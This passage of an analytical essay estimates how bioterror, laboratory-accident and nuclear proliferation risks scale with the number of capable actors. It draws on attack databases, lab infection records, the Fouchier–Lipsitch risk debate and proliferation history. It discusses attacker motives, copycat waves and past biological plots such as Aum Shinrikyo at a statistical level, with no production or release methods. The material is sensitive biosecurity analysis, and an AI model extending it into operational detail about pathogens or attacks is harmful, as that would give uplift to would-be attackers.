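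If the FBI was right, the attacker had the skill and access that Aum lacked but probably did not share Aum's aim of mass killing. Righetti mentions the suspicion that Ivins hoped to win support for his anthrax vaccine research. According to Bleek, these are the only two known cases in which non-state actors tried to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. A tool that gave novices expert skills would matter a great deal in a case like Aum's but not at all in the anthrax case, where the danger would have depended on how many specialists worked with the material and how well their employers knew them.

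### How often capable people try

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and nobody knows how many people could have done what Aum attempted. Righetti therefore compares other kinds of violence for which the number of capable people is roughly known. The last column below shows each rate applied to a population of one million.

| Who tried | Recorded cases | Person-years per case | One case expected every |
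|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who crashed deliberately | 6 (1970–2024) | 3 million | 3 years |
| US mass shooters | 845 (1976–2018) | 12 million | 12 years |
| US mass shooters in public places | 158 (1976–2018) | 66 million | 66 years |
| Graduates who sought biological agents other than toxins, alone | about 6 (1993–2024) | 100 million | 100 years |
| Would-be assassins of US presidents | 32 (since 1945) | 400 million | 400 years |

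The rates differ by a factor of more than 100. If 30,000 people can create new pathogens, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume, the pilots' rate implies one attempt every 100 years, and the assassins' rate implies one every 13,000 years.

Righetti's main text gives the assassins' rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix figure fits the arithmetic, since some 175 million adults over 75 years make about 13 billion person-years, or about 400 million for each of the 32 plots. Righetti uses the higher figure in the main text to support an attempt rate of about 0.1 per million people a year, but the corrected figure is 0.0025 per million.

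Pilots are the closest real equivalent to people who could kill many others by pressing a button. On every flight, they could kill a hundred or more people within minutes. About one pilot in 100,000 deliberately crashes a passenger plane over a 30-year career, which is ten times the one person in a million whom Bostrom thinks might destroy civilisation if they could. But a suicidal pilot may be indifferent to whether the passengers die, and starting an epidemic would be an unusual way to commit suicide. Pilots also pass medical checks that most people never face. The rate is uncertain because investigators suspect suicide in some other crashes, and because the calculation applies a recent count of pilots to the whole period, although there were fewer in 1970.

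The pilots' cases are also evidence on whether willingness is a fixed trait. Pilots make many flights before they can fly an airliner, so these pilots did not act at their first opportunity. Either something changed or a plan took time to form. For people like them, the risk keeps accumulating with actor-years.

Some mass shooters want to kill strangers indiscriminately, which is closer to the motive for starting an epidemic. The number of people capable of a mass shooting is uncertain, however. Righetti calculates the rate over all American adults, but if only a third of them had a suitable gun within reach, the rate per capable person would be three times higher. Plots against presidents take weeks or months to prepare, as a biological attack would, but they have one heavily guarded target and a motive that is usually directed at one person.

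Righetti judges that attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than any of these forms of violence. A rate ten times lower than that of public mass shootings would be one attempt per 660 million person-years. But Righetti also expects more than one attempt per 500 million person-years, based on researcher Rose Hadshar's review of past CBRN plots, which asked who would have chosen a pandemic agent if it had been feasible. The upper limit on the rate is therefore below the lower limit. This inconsistency is understandable with evidence this thin, but it means that the comparisons can't settle the attempt rate to within a factor of ten.

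### Do attempts rise with access?

The databases count attempts but not the number of people who could have made them, so they can't directly give an elasticity. The trend over time is reassuring, though. CBRN events rose rapidly in the early 1990s but have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Over the same period, biological skills spread widely. Hundreds of teams of school and university students now enter an annual competition in engineering organisms (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023, *Existential Terrorism*). If attempts rose in proportion to the number of people with relevant skills, they should have become more frequent.

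The decline has other explanations. Binder notes that the rises and falls in abandoned and foiled plots seem to match periods of stronger enforcement. Much of the violence also came from particular organisations, which gained and lost territory for reasons unrelated to biology. Most importantly, the students learned useful techniques but did not gain the ability to cause a pandemic. The trend therefore reflects how people behaved with partial access, and they may behave differently once the last hard step becomes easy.

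Comparisons across places and weapons suggest that access matters. Chemicals are easier to obtain than pathogens, and 77% of the events in START's database involve chemicals. At least 43% of attacks took place in areas with an active insurgency, where large groups often have money and a fairly secure base. The rate of mass shootings in the United States, where guns are easy to buy, is four to six times that in the rest of the world, though the country differs in many other ways.

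It is unclear whether skilled people are more willing to attempt mass killing. Guarrieri and Meisel compared two START datasets on extremists and found no evidence that education affects whether someone pursues chemical or biological weapons, Maryland Today reports. Published sources give the education of only 148 of the 541 people in START's database of perpetrators. Of those 148, 54 had some postgraduate education. That share, more than a third, is probably too high, because reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

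The effort an attack requires may matter as much as the ability to carry it out. Righetti counts someone as seriously intending to start an epidemic only if they would work on it for at least a month, which excludes people who would merely press a button or tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. A tool that makes an attack quicker and more reliable could therefore raise the attempt rate among people who were already capable, as well as making more people capable. If it multiplied the number of capable people by ten and doubled the rate at which each of them tries, attempts would rise 20-fold, an elasticity of 1.3.

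### Easier weapons

Most people who want to kill don't need a CBRN weapon. Perpetrators are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, and at least 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell returned to planning a chemical attack, which the authorities stopped. More plotters may have switched to conventional weapons, because investigators of a successful bombing may never learn that the bomber first considered a CBRN weapon.

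The elasticity stays low as long as guns and bombs are easier to use and serve the attacker's purpose, because attackers choose them instead. Making a difficult biological attack somewhat easier then changes few decisions. If a biological attack became easier than a comparable conventional one, the same practical reasoning would draw people towards it, producing something like a threshold effect without any change in motives.

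Some attackers would not switch from conventional weapons to contagious diseases. A group that wants political concessions can get attention with a bomb, and a contagious disease might kill its own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread. Someone who wants to kill most of humanity cannot do it with conventional weapons, so easy access to guns would not keep them from seeking pathogens. These people are much rarer, but their attempts would depend most directly on access to pathogens.

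### Copycats and waves

Attempts also influence one another. START's records contain three main surges in attacks, caused by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. They also contain an exceptional number of reports from China in 1998, when the Chinese government attributed 22 events to one group. There are therefore far more events than independent decisions to take up such weapons.

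People outside an organisation can also imitate it. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that people inspired by a group but unconnected to it carried out half of them. Some studies have found that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. But a frightening event doesn't always have this effect. Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

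Waves of attacks matter most where responders could handle two attacks in a year but not a third. If attacks are independent and average 0.1 a year, the chance of three or more in a year is only 0.015%. If instead one year in ten is a wave year with 0.82 expected attacks, and other years have 0.02, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of three or more in a randomly chosen year rises to 0.5%, more than 30 times as high. A long quiet period is poor evidence of how many attacks a wave year would bring.

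Copycats can also push the elasticity above 1, because an attack has more potential imitators when more people are capable. Suppose each attempt inspires 0.05 further attempts on average, and each of those inspires others at the same rate. Each original attempt then leads to 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05, attempts in total, including itself. With ten times as many capable people, each attempt might inspire 0.5 others, which raises that total to 2. There would also be ten times as many original attempts, so the number of all attempts would rise 19-fold. Nobody has measured the rate of imitation for catastrophic weapons, so this calculation shows only how a moderate effect could grow.

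### Plots that nobody recorded

START uses only published sources. The United States accounts for 21% of the events it records, and Binder attributes a similar excess of Americans among recorded perpetrators mainly to the relative openness of US courts. Even in the United States, no rule requires local authorities to report every foiled plot to the federal government. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts interviewed for the study felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is more than 30 times the rate of public incidents.

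Hidden attempts don't necessarily mean that the present hazard is higher. A mass killing would be hard to miss, so nearly all unrecorded attempts are failures. If the true number of attempts is 30 times the recorded number, the probability of success per attempt must be about 30 times lower than estimated from the records, and the estimated rate of successful attempts stays the same.

Hidden failures become important when the technology improves. Suppose the record shows one success every 33 years. There could be 0.3 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, or ten attempts a year, each with a 0.3% chance. If a new tool gave everyone a 10% chance, the rate of success would stay the same in the first case but rise to one a year in the second. Forecasts of how AI might change the risk therefore depend heavily on how many plots failed so early that only the police knew of them.

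### Why attempts say little about the worst case

Even a complete count of attempts would not show how much harm an attack could do. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Most killed only a few people, but the distribution has a heavy tail, so very large attacks are much more common than under a bell curve. For attacks with at least ten deaths, severity roughly follows a power law, and an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare.

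The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest event in the data. Clauset and Woodard nevertheless estimated the chance of at least one attack of that size during the period at 11% to 35%. Anyone judging terrorism by its typical attack, or even by the worst one up to 2000, would have badly underestimated how many people an attack could kill.

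In a power law this steep, the deadliest 1% of attacks that kill ten or more people account for about a quarter of the deaths from such attacks. With ten times as many attacks, the worst one is typically about five times as deadly, even if no attacker becomes more capable. The chance that at least one attack exceeds a given death toll rises in proportion to the number of attacks, as long as that chance is small.

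The shape of the tail matters far more, however. About 1,000 attacks in the data killed ten or more people, or 25 a year. Extending the power law to a million deaths gives one attack that deadly every 400,000 years. If an attack ten times as deadly were only ten times as rare, there would be one every 4,000 years. The recorded attacks killed at most 3,000 people each, so the data can't establish which slope applies at a million. The power law may not extend that far, because bombs and guns kill people within reach, whereas a contagious disease could keep spreading after the attacker had stopped. A new kind of weapon would have its own distribution of deaths, which can't be inferred from past bombings.

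### Motive, rhetoric and means

Torres has collected cases of people who might want to destroy the world and worries that technology will give such people the means. Righetti regards only about three of 15 cases in that collection as close parallels to someone who would start an epidemic. Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that the motive exists. They cite apocalyptic cults and the radical environmental group RISE, which wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened group. But they find that such ambitions have always far exceeded capabilities, and conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

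Some scholars doubt that the desire to destroy humanity is as common as apocalyptic rhetoric suggests. Justin Meggitt (2020), in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, warns that the label produces false positives, because groups can talk about the end of the world to recruit members or hold them together in hard times. Mark Juergensmeyer (2003), in *Terror in the Mind of God*, interviewed members of Aum and concluded that the cult did not aim to annihilate humanity. Its members expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and then hold power in Japan. But Kallenborn and Ackerman believe that Aum itself wanted to start the war.

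This disagreement affects the estimated rate because there are so few cases. Hadshar's review found the equivalent of about 2.5 actors since 1970 who would have chosen a pandemic agent, and Aum was the only strong case among them. Removing it would lower the estimated rate by up to 40%. Aum would still have been dangerous, because a group that expects to survive a catastrophe may be willing to kill millions. A lack of true omnicidal intent makes extinction less likely but offers less protection against smaller catastrophes.

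Surveys support Meggitt's caution about assuming that people intend to do what they say. Righetti estimated how many Americans endorse jihadist or far-right violence and compared this with the number of extremist crimes. Each year, between one in 6,000 and one in 22,000 supporters commits such a crime, and there is about one killing per 115,000 to 650,000 supporters. Counting members of an online forum that praises human extinction would therefore greatly overstate the number of likely attackers.

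Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. They take comfort that this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and that a group needs a shared ideology, while few ideologies favour killing everyone. Groups are also easier to catch. In one study that Righetti cites, lone terrorists remained free for an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. Both protections depend on an attack needing several people. If technology let one person do the work of a group, that person would not have to persuade anyone else, and the risk would depend on the number of capable individuals.

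## Accident records as the number of high-containment laboratories grows

Records of laboratory accidents come closer than the terrorism databases to giving both the number of events and the number of places where they could happen. Researchers can count the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, infections happen there often enough to estimate a rate, and the accidents don't depend on anyone's motive. The records are therefore a good place to look for risk that grows in proportion to the number of laboratories.

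### How many laboratories there are

Laboratories fall into four biosafety levels. Most research on pathogens takes place at level 2, and level 3 adds measures such as double doors and inward airflow. Level 4 is for lethal diseases with few or no treatments, and most staff there wear sealed suits with their own air supply. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 level-4 laboratories in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Of these, 51 were operating and 15 were only planned.

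The longer trend depends on the starting count. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with 25 about a decade earlier, which would be nearly a threefold rise. But *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* put the number at 38 in 2010 and 2011, and a rise from 38 to 51 working laboratories is only a third. Other totals differ even more. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite one count of 110 level-4 laboratories and another, by the World Health Organization, of 43. According to Zoppè (2022), in *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, one reason for such gaps is that a single site may hold several independent units. Another is that armies and companies keep some laboratories secret.

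Level-3 laboratories are far more numerous. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey that found 3,515 in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, though CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no comprehensive list exists. Most of these laboratories do not work on anything that could cause a pandemic. The most disputed research modifies bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between mammals, and only 14 laboratories were doing it in 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. The number of capable sites is therefore 14, about 50 or several thousand, depending on the type of accident.

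### From infections to expected deaths

Two analyses from 2014 used accident reports to estimate the risk from work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. One was by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, and the other was *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014). Both relied on reports from US laboratories registered to hold especially dangerous agents. Between 2004 and 2010, staff in biosafety level 3 laboratories caught four infections that nobody detected or reported at the time, so they could have carried them home. There were an average of 292 laboratories over those seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years in total, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

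This figure is probably too low, because the 292 laboratories include some at levels 2 and 4, while the four infections all happened at level 3. It is also imprecise, because four events are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.5%.

By Sotos's formula, with laboratories in place of people, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

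Most escapes would not start a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester estimate that one infected worker would have a 1% to 30% chance of starting one, depending on how contagious the virus is, how the worker commutes and whether contacts go into quarantine. Ten laboratories would then have a 0.2% to 6% chance of causing a pandemic within ten years. The paper's best-known figure, 27%, comes from a worst case in which each laboratory has a 2.4% chance of an escape every year. That rate comes from a government assessment of the risk of a livestock virus escaping from a planned laboratory in Kansas, so it is a poor guide to infections among influenza researchers. The 27% is also miscalculated, because Klotz and Sylvester multiplied the 91% chance of at least one escape by 30%, as if there could be only one. Several escapes are likely in this scenario, and if each has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic,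 the overall chance is 51%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby used a higher range, 5% to 60%, for the chance that an infection spreads worldwide. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports their result as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year, although multiplying the lowest probability by the lowest death toll gives only 200.

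For 14 laboratories, these rates imply one pandemic every 70 to 700 years. For all 3,515 level-3 laboratories, they would imply anywhere from one every three years to three or four a year, which has not happened. The rates can apply only to the few laboratories that work with viruses able to cause a pandemic. Many more ordinary high-containment laboratories would therefore leave this hazard almost unchanged, while ten more laboratories doing the disputed research would nearly double it.

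### Once in 33 billion years

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam does this kind of research, started from the same US reports. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spreads to others far less often than once in 33 billion years. He argued that a historical average ignores the particular virus and precautions. His adjustments lower the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range about 40 million-fold.

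| Fouchier's reason for lowering the risk | Reduction |
|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus | 4-fold |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4-fold |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, experienced staff working in pairs | 10-fold |
| Vaccination of staff | 3-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5-fold |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100-fold |
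| Quarantine after any exposure | 100-fold |
| The viruses are adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold |

Fouchier based the figures for vaccines and drugs on published studies, but he acknowledged that the tenfold reduction for equipment and training was an assumption, since nobody has measured it. He also thought the estimated death tolls were unrealistic, because a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread poorly among people and because doctors never see the mild cases that would lower the fatality rate if counted.

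In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that seeing no viral infections does not make the rate zero. No cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, barely below the original 0.2%. Workers in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom had caught infections in high-containment laboratories. They also preferred to measure risk by hours worked, because some people with access to a laboratory rarely enter it. At one US research institute, staff caught three infections in 634,500 hours of level-3 work, or about 1% per full-time year. Dividing the four infections in the national reports by everyone who had access gives 0.006% per person a year, so the choice of denominator changes the risk per person more than 150-fold.

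In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) accepted the low infection rate for the sake of argument. One infection per million laboratory-years gives a 0.03% chance of an escape over 300 laboratory-years. If a tenth of escapes caused pandemics that killed 140 million people, the expected toll would still be 4,200 deaths. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz gave no scientific reason for any particular adjustment for safety measures. Klotz replied that Fouchier had ignored the expected deaths.

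Most of the gap comes from an assumption neither man stated, that the safeguards fail independently. Fouchier's reductions can be multiplied together only if the failure of one safeguard leaves the others intact. But drugs and quarantine both require someone to notice the exposure. Together they cut the risk 500-fold if staff notice every exposure, but only about tenfold if staff miss one in ten. Missed exposures alone would still leave his estimate at once in 650 million years, so the larger worry is a mistake that bypasses every safeguard at once. If such a mistake infected someone once in 10,000 laboratory-years, and 5% of those infections started a pandemic, this route alone would cause a pandemic every 200,000 laboratory-years, about 165,000 times as often as Fouchier calculated.

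Garbuglia and colleagues recount that in 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) contaminated a mild strain of influenza with a deadly one and sent it to another laboratory, where staff discovered the error. Vaccines and sealed cabinets protect people less when they believe they are handling something harmless. Rozell (2015) reports in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* that critics drew the same lesson from similar errors. The estimate of once in 33 billion years applies to a laboratory where the safety plan works as written, but most of the real risk probably comes from cases where it doesn't.

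But Fouchier was right that the next pandemic is more likely to come from nature. He estimated that natural influenza pandemics occur about once every 30 years. Even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would cause a pandemic once every 70 to 700 years.

### The commissioned assessment

The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, and the National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the research's risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's 2016 report suggested that accidents in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. This fiftyfold range is for the whole country's research, but it overlaps with Lipsitch and Inglesby's earlier estimate for a single laboratory.

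*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then scales the figure up. Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, which doubles the risk. If a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, the world total is four times the American one. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Multiplying by four assumes that a unit of research is equally dangerous everywhere. The elasticity of 1 is therefore an assumption, as it is in most estimates of this kind.

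Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the firm, later called for basic research into how accidents happen (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017). Until someone does that research, a more elaborate model will mostly combine the same few guesses.

### What the incident collections found

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, gathered 71 incidents from journals, news reports, government documents and freedom-of-information requests. Most were accidents in research laboratories, often involving a needle or an airborne release, and few caused deaths. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Many of the American cases became known because a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked universities for their records from 2003 to 2006. Manheim and Lewis call their list a lower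 bound and warn that the scarcity of cases before 2003 probably reflects poor records.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Half of the infections involved a single kind of salmonella, and 109 of those belonged to one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three of the 309 involved pathogens in the highest risk group. Because the infections mostly involved common germs in ordinary laboratories, dividing the total by the number of level-4 laboratories would not give a meaningful infection rate for those laboratories.

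Garbuglia and colleagues write that expired disinfectant led to an airborne release of brucella bacteria in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, and that health authorities had reported 10,528 cases by November 2020. That single release led to 34 times as many cases as there are infected laboratory workers in Blacksell's entire collection. It did not become an epidemic because brucellosis rarely passes from person to person.

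SARS spreads from person to person. Laboratory workers caught it in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and in Beijing it passed to between six and 11 people outside the laboratory, one of whom died. The infections in Singapore and Taiwan did not spread, and none of the three incidents started an epidemic. None of the 11 infections in the US reports of 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else either, but none of them involved a contagious virus. Fouchier's remark that onward transmission is uncommon is true of laboratory infections in general, but it may not hold for the viruses that matter most here.

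Canadian records show how much the published literature misses. Canadian laboratories must report incidents by law. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) lists 928 reported incidents between 2016 and 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections in six years, while Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in the published literature over almost 22 years. Mandatory reporting therefore turned up about 11 times as many infections a year.

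### The influenza of 1977

A laboratory accident may already have caused a pandemic. In 1977 an influenza virus that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared and infected millions of people. It closely resembled strains from around 1950, whereas a virus that had kept circulating should have changed a great deal. Manheim and Lewis think people almost certainly reintroduced it, but they are not sure how. It could have escaped from research or a weapons programme, come from a trial of a live vaccine, or been released on purpose.

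Klotz and Sylvester list the 1977 influenza pandemic among outbreaks that began in laboratories. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that even if the virus did escape from a laboratory, this would be little evidence of how well modern containment works, because researchers then took few precautions and tested live strains on volunteers.

How to measure the risk depends on where the virus came from. If it escaped from a laboratory, the risk depends on how many laboratories keep old strains. If it came from a vaccine trial, the risk depends on how often people inject or inhale imperfectly weakened viruses, and the number of laboratories hardly matters. If it came from a weapons programme, the risk depends on what states do.

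The case also affects the estimated rate of pandemics caused by laboratories, mainly by making a very low rate unlikely. If laboratories have caused no pandemic in the past 50 years, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to one every 17 years. If they caused the 1977 pandemic, the rate could be as high as about one every ten years and is unlikely to be below one every 1,000 years. These estimates exclude Covid-19, whose origin is also disputed.

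### Whether each new laboratory adds the same risk

Countries new to high-containment laboratories may run them less safely. King's College London found that most planned level-4 laboratories will be in countries with relatively low scores for governance and stability, and five of the countries with new plans have never had a level-4 laboratory. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* notes that no global body enforces the World Health Organization's safety guidelines. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a level-3 laboratory lack biosafety rules or mandatory training. TranSpread's *Adherence to biosafety and biosecurity protocols* (2026) describes a survey in Benin that rated 42% of 96 medical and veterinary laboratories as very high risk. But these were ordinary laboratories, and the surveyors assessed practices and equipment,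 not accident records.

Experience and better equipment tend to reduce accidents. Workers in the US weapons programme at Fort Detrick caught 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year at one large site, before modern safety cabinets were routine. From 2004 to 2010, all the registered US laboratories together reported fewer than two a year. Garbuglia and colleagues cite tests with fluorescent tracers in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps, depending partly on their experience. But most of the nine infected Canadians were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years, perhaps because such people do the most hours of risky work. Laboratories also don't always learn from accidents. Manheim and Lewis describe one at the University of New Mexico that had a second accident the year after its first.

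Improvements in safety practice can hide the effect of new, riskier laboratories on the total number of accidents. If 50 laboratories each have a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, the expected total is 0.1 escapes per year. If 50 more open, each with three times that risk, the total rises to 0.4. The number of laboratories has doubled and the expected escapes have quadrupled, an elasticity of 2. If better practice then halves the rate everywhere, the total falls to 0.2. Anyone comparing only the totals would see escapes double along with laboratories and conclude that each laboratory adds the same risk.

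Laboratories also expose one another to dangerous pathogens. In 2004 and 2005, a supplier of routine test kits sent samples of a strain related to the 1957 pandemic virus to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. Nobody became infected. The more laboratories receive such kits, the more of them a single mistake can expose. If more laboratories also meant more suppliers making such mistakes, this part of the risk would grow faster than the number of laboratories.

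The records can't show which of these effects is strongest. At 0.2% per laboratory per year, the 51 working level-4 laboratories would have about one infection per decade between them, so it could take many decades to notice that new laboratories were twice as dangerous as the rest. Under-reporting makes comparisons between countries misleading. North America accounts for 79% of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, but it does much of the research and publishes more of its accidents. A country with no reported accidents may have excellent laboratories, very few laboratories or no one who reports. Trends over time are also unreliable, because a new reporting law can increase the number of recorded accidents even while laboratories become safer. Without knowing how many people work at each level, for how many hours and on what, nobody can tell whether accidents have risen because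 there is more work or because the work is less safe.

### From accidents to deliberate misuse

Staff at high-containment laboratories probably have accidents much more often than they attempt deliberate attacks. About 10,600 Americans had approved access to the most dangerous agents in 2010. At the rate in the national reports, one of them would catch a level-3 infection about every 20 months. If they tried to kill people at the same rate as airline pilots, there would be one attempt every 280 years. However, Gryphon judged the two risks about equal, which makes sense only if attempts are more frequent than this or far more harmful than the average accident.

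Deliberate releases could well be more harmful than accidents. Laboratory accidents involve whatever pathogen people are working on, which is usually mild or treatable, and the infected person normally wants treatment and has good reason to protect family and colleagues. Quarantine, vaccination and prompt reporting all depend on that cooperation. An attacker would choose the pathogen and would not report the exposure, so the largest reductions in Fouchier's risk estimate would no longer apply.

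The risks of accident and deliberate misuse still share a source, because every new laboratory trains more people and gives them access to pathogens. Manheim and Lewis suggest that a large biodefence effort may create a greater terrorist threat than the one it is meant to counter, citing the 2001 anthrax letters as an example. Training makes a person less likely to cause an accident but more able to cause harm on purpose. A country that staffs its new laboratories well could therefore see its accident rate fall while its number of capable actors rises.

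The accident rate cannot be used to estimate the risk from people who work outside registered laboratories. Nobody knows how many there are, and their mistakes would be recorded only if someone fell ill and a doctor identified the cause.

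## Nuclear and biological weapons programmes run by states

States have more money, staff and time than any terrorist group, so their weapons programmes show how actors behave when resources are no longer the main obstacle. Nuclear programmes are also visible enough for historians to count, so we can check old forecasts against what happened.

The most famous forecast came from the US president John F. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time, and Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. The actual number was six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, after India's 1974 test. That test led the CIA to judge that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to follow. In 1982 some analysts expected 20 to 30 new nuclear states by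 the end of the century, according to a student thesis by Marisa. Since 1974 only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, and South Africa has dismantled its own.

Even the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, a sceptic of these alarms, overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he noted that seven states had acquired them in 35 years and thought the pace unlikely to change much. At one new nuclear state every five years, there would now be 16, more than there actually are.

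Kennedy, however, was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast described what might happen if the talks failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban in August 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968. Fear that 25 countries would have nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the number lower.

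### Why capable states outnumber armed ones

*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (two summaries of the study differ), and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. About 60% of the states that launched a programme succeeded, and several of the others, such as South Korea and Libya, gave up under foreign pressure before reaching the limit of their abilities. A state's decision to start a programme and keep going seems to matter at least as much as its skill.

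Many states could build nuclear weapons but haven't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) estimate that roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members have complete knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle. Together with the nine nuclear-armed states, that makes about 19 capable actors.

Civilian nuclear programmes train engineers and supply equipment that could help a state build weapons, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* identifies two effects that make this less likely. A civilian programme makes it more likely that outsiders will detect a parallel weapons programme and put pressure on the government. It also makes sanctions more damaging, because the country's reactors need foreign fuel and parts. Both effects exist largely because governments feared from the start that nuclear energy would spread the bomb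 and built controls around it. Many states also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and would risk losing that protection if they built their own.

States that seek nuclear weapons may fear attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Robison and two co-authors compared nuclear weapons programmes with outbreaks of armed conflict across many countries, and found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely others were to attack it. Once it had them, the risk dropped sharply, though not below that of states without a programme. The danger of such attacks depends on how many states are approaching the bomb, so it can rise even when the number of states that have it stays the same.

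The number of nuclear-armed states is still nine in 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January. But the restraints on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February without a replacement. In May the NPT's review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

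In August 2026 the US government sent Congress a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia that includes a path to uranium enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/27/26* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) reported a survey in which a majority of South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons. By mid-October senators were trying to block the Saudi deal and the United States was considering new strikes on Iran, according to reports in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026). No tenth nuclear power has emerged, but these events suggest that the number of nuclear powers stays low because of continuing effort. If that effort failed, several capable states might arm within a few years of one another.

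### From five possessors to ten

Most governments take it for granted that the danger grows as more states acquire nuclear weapons, but some scholars disagree. Knopf's *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* describes "proliferation optimists", who see virtually no risk that the weapons would go off if more countries had them. Many of them favour selective proliferation because they believe nuclear deterrence also prevents large conventional wars.

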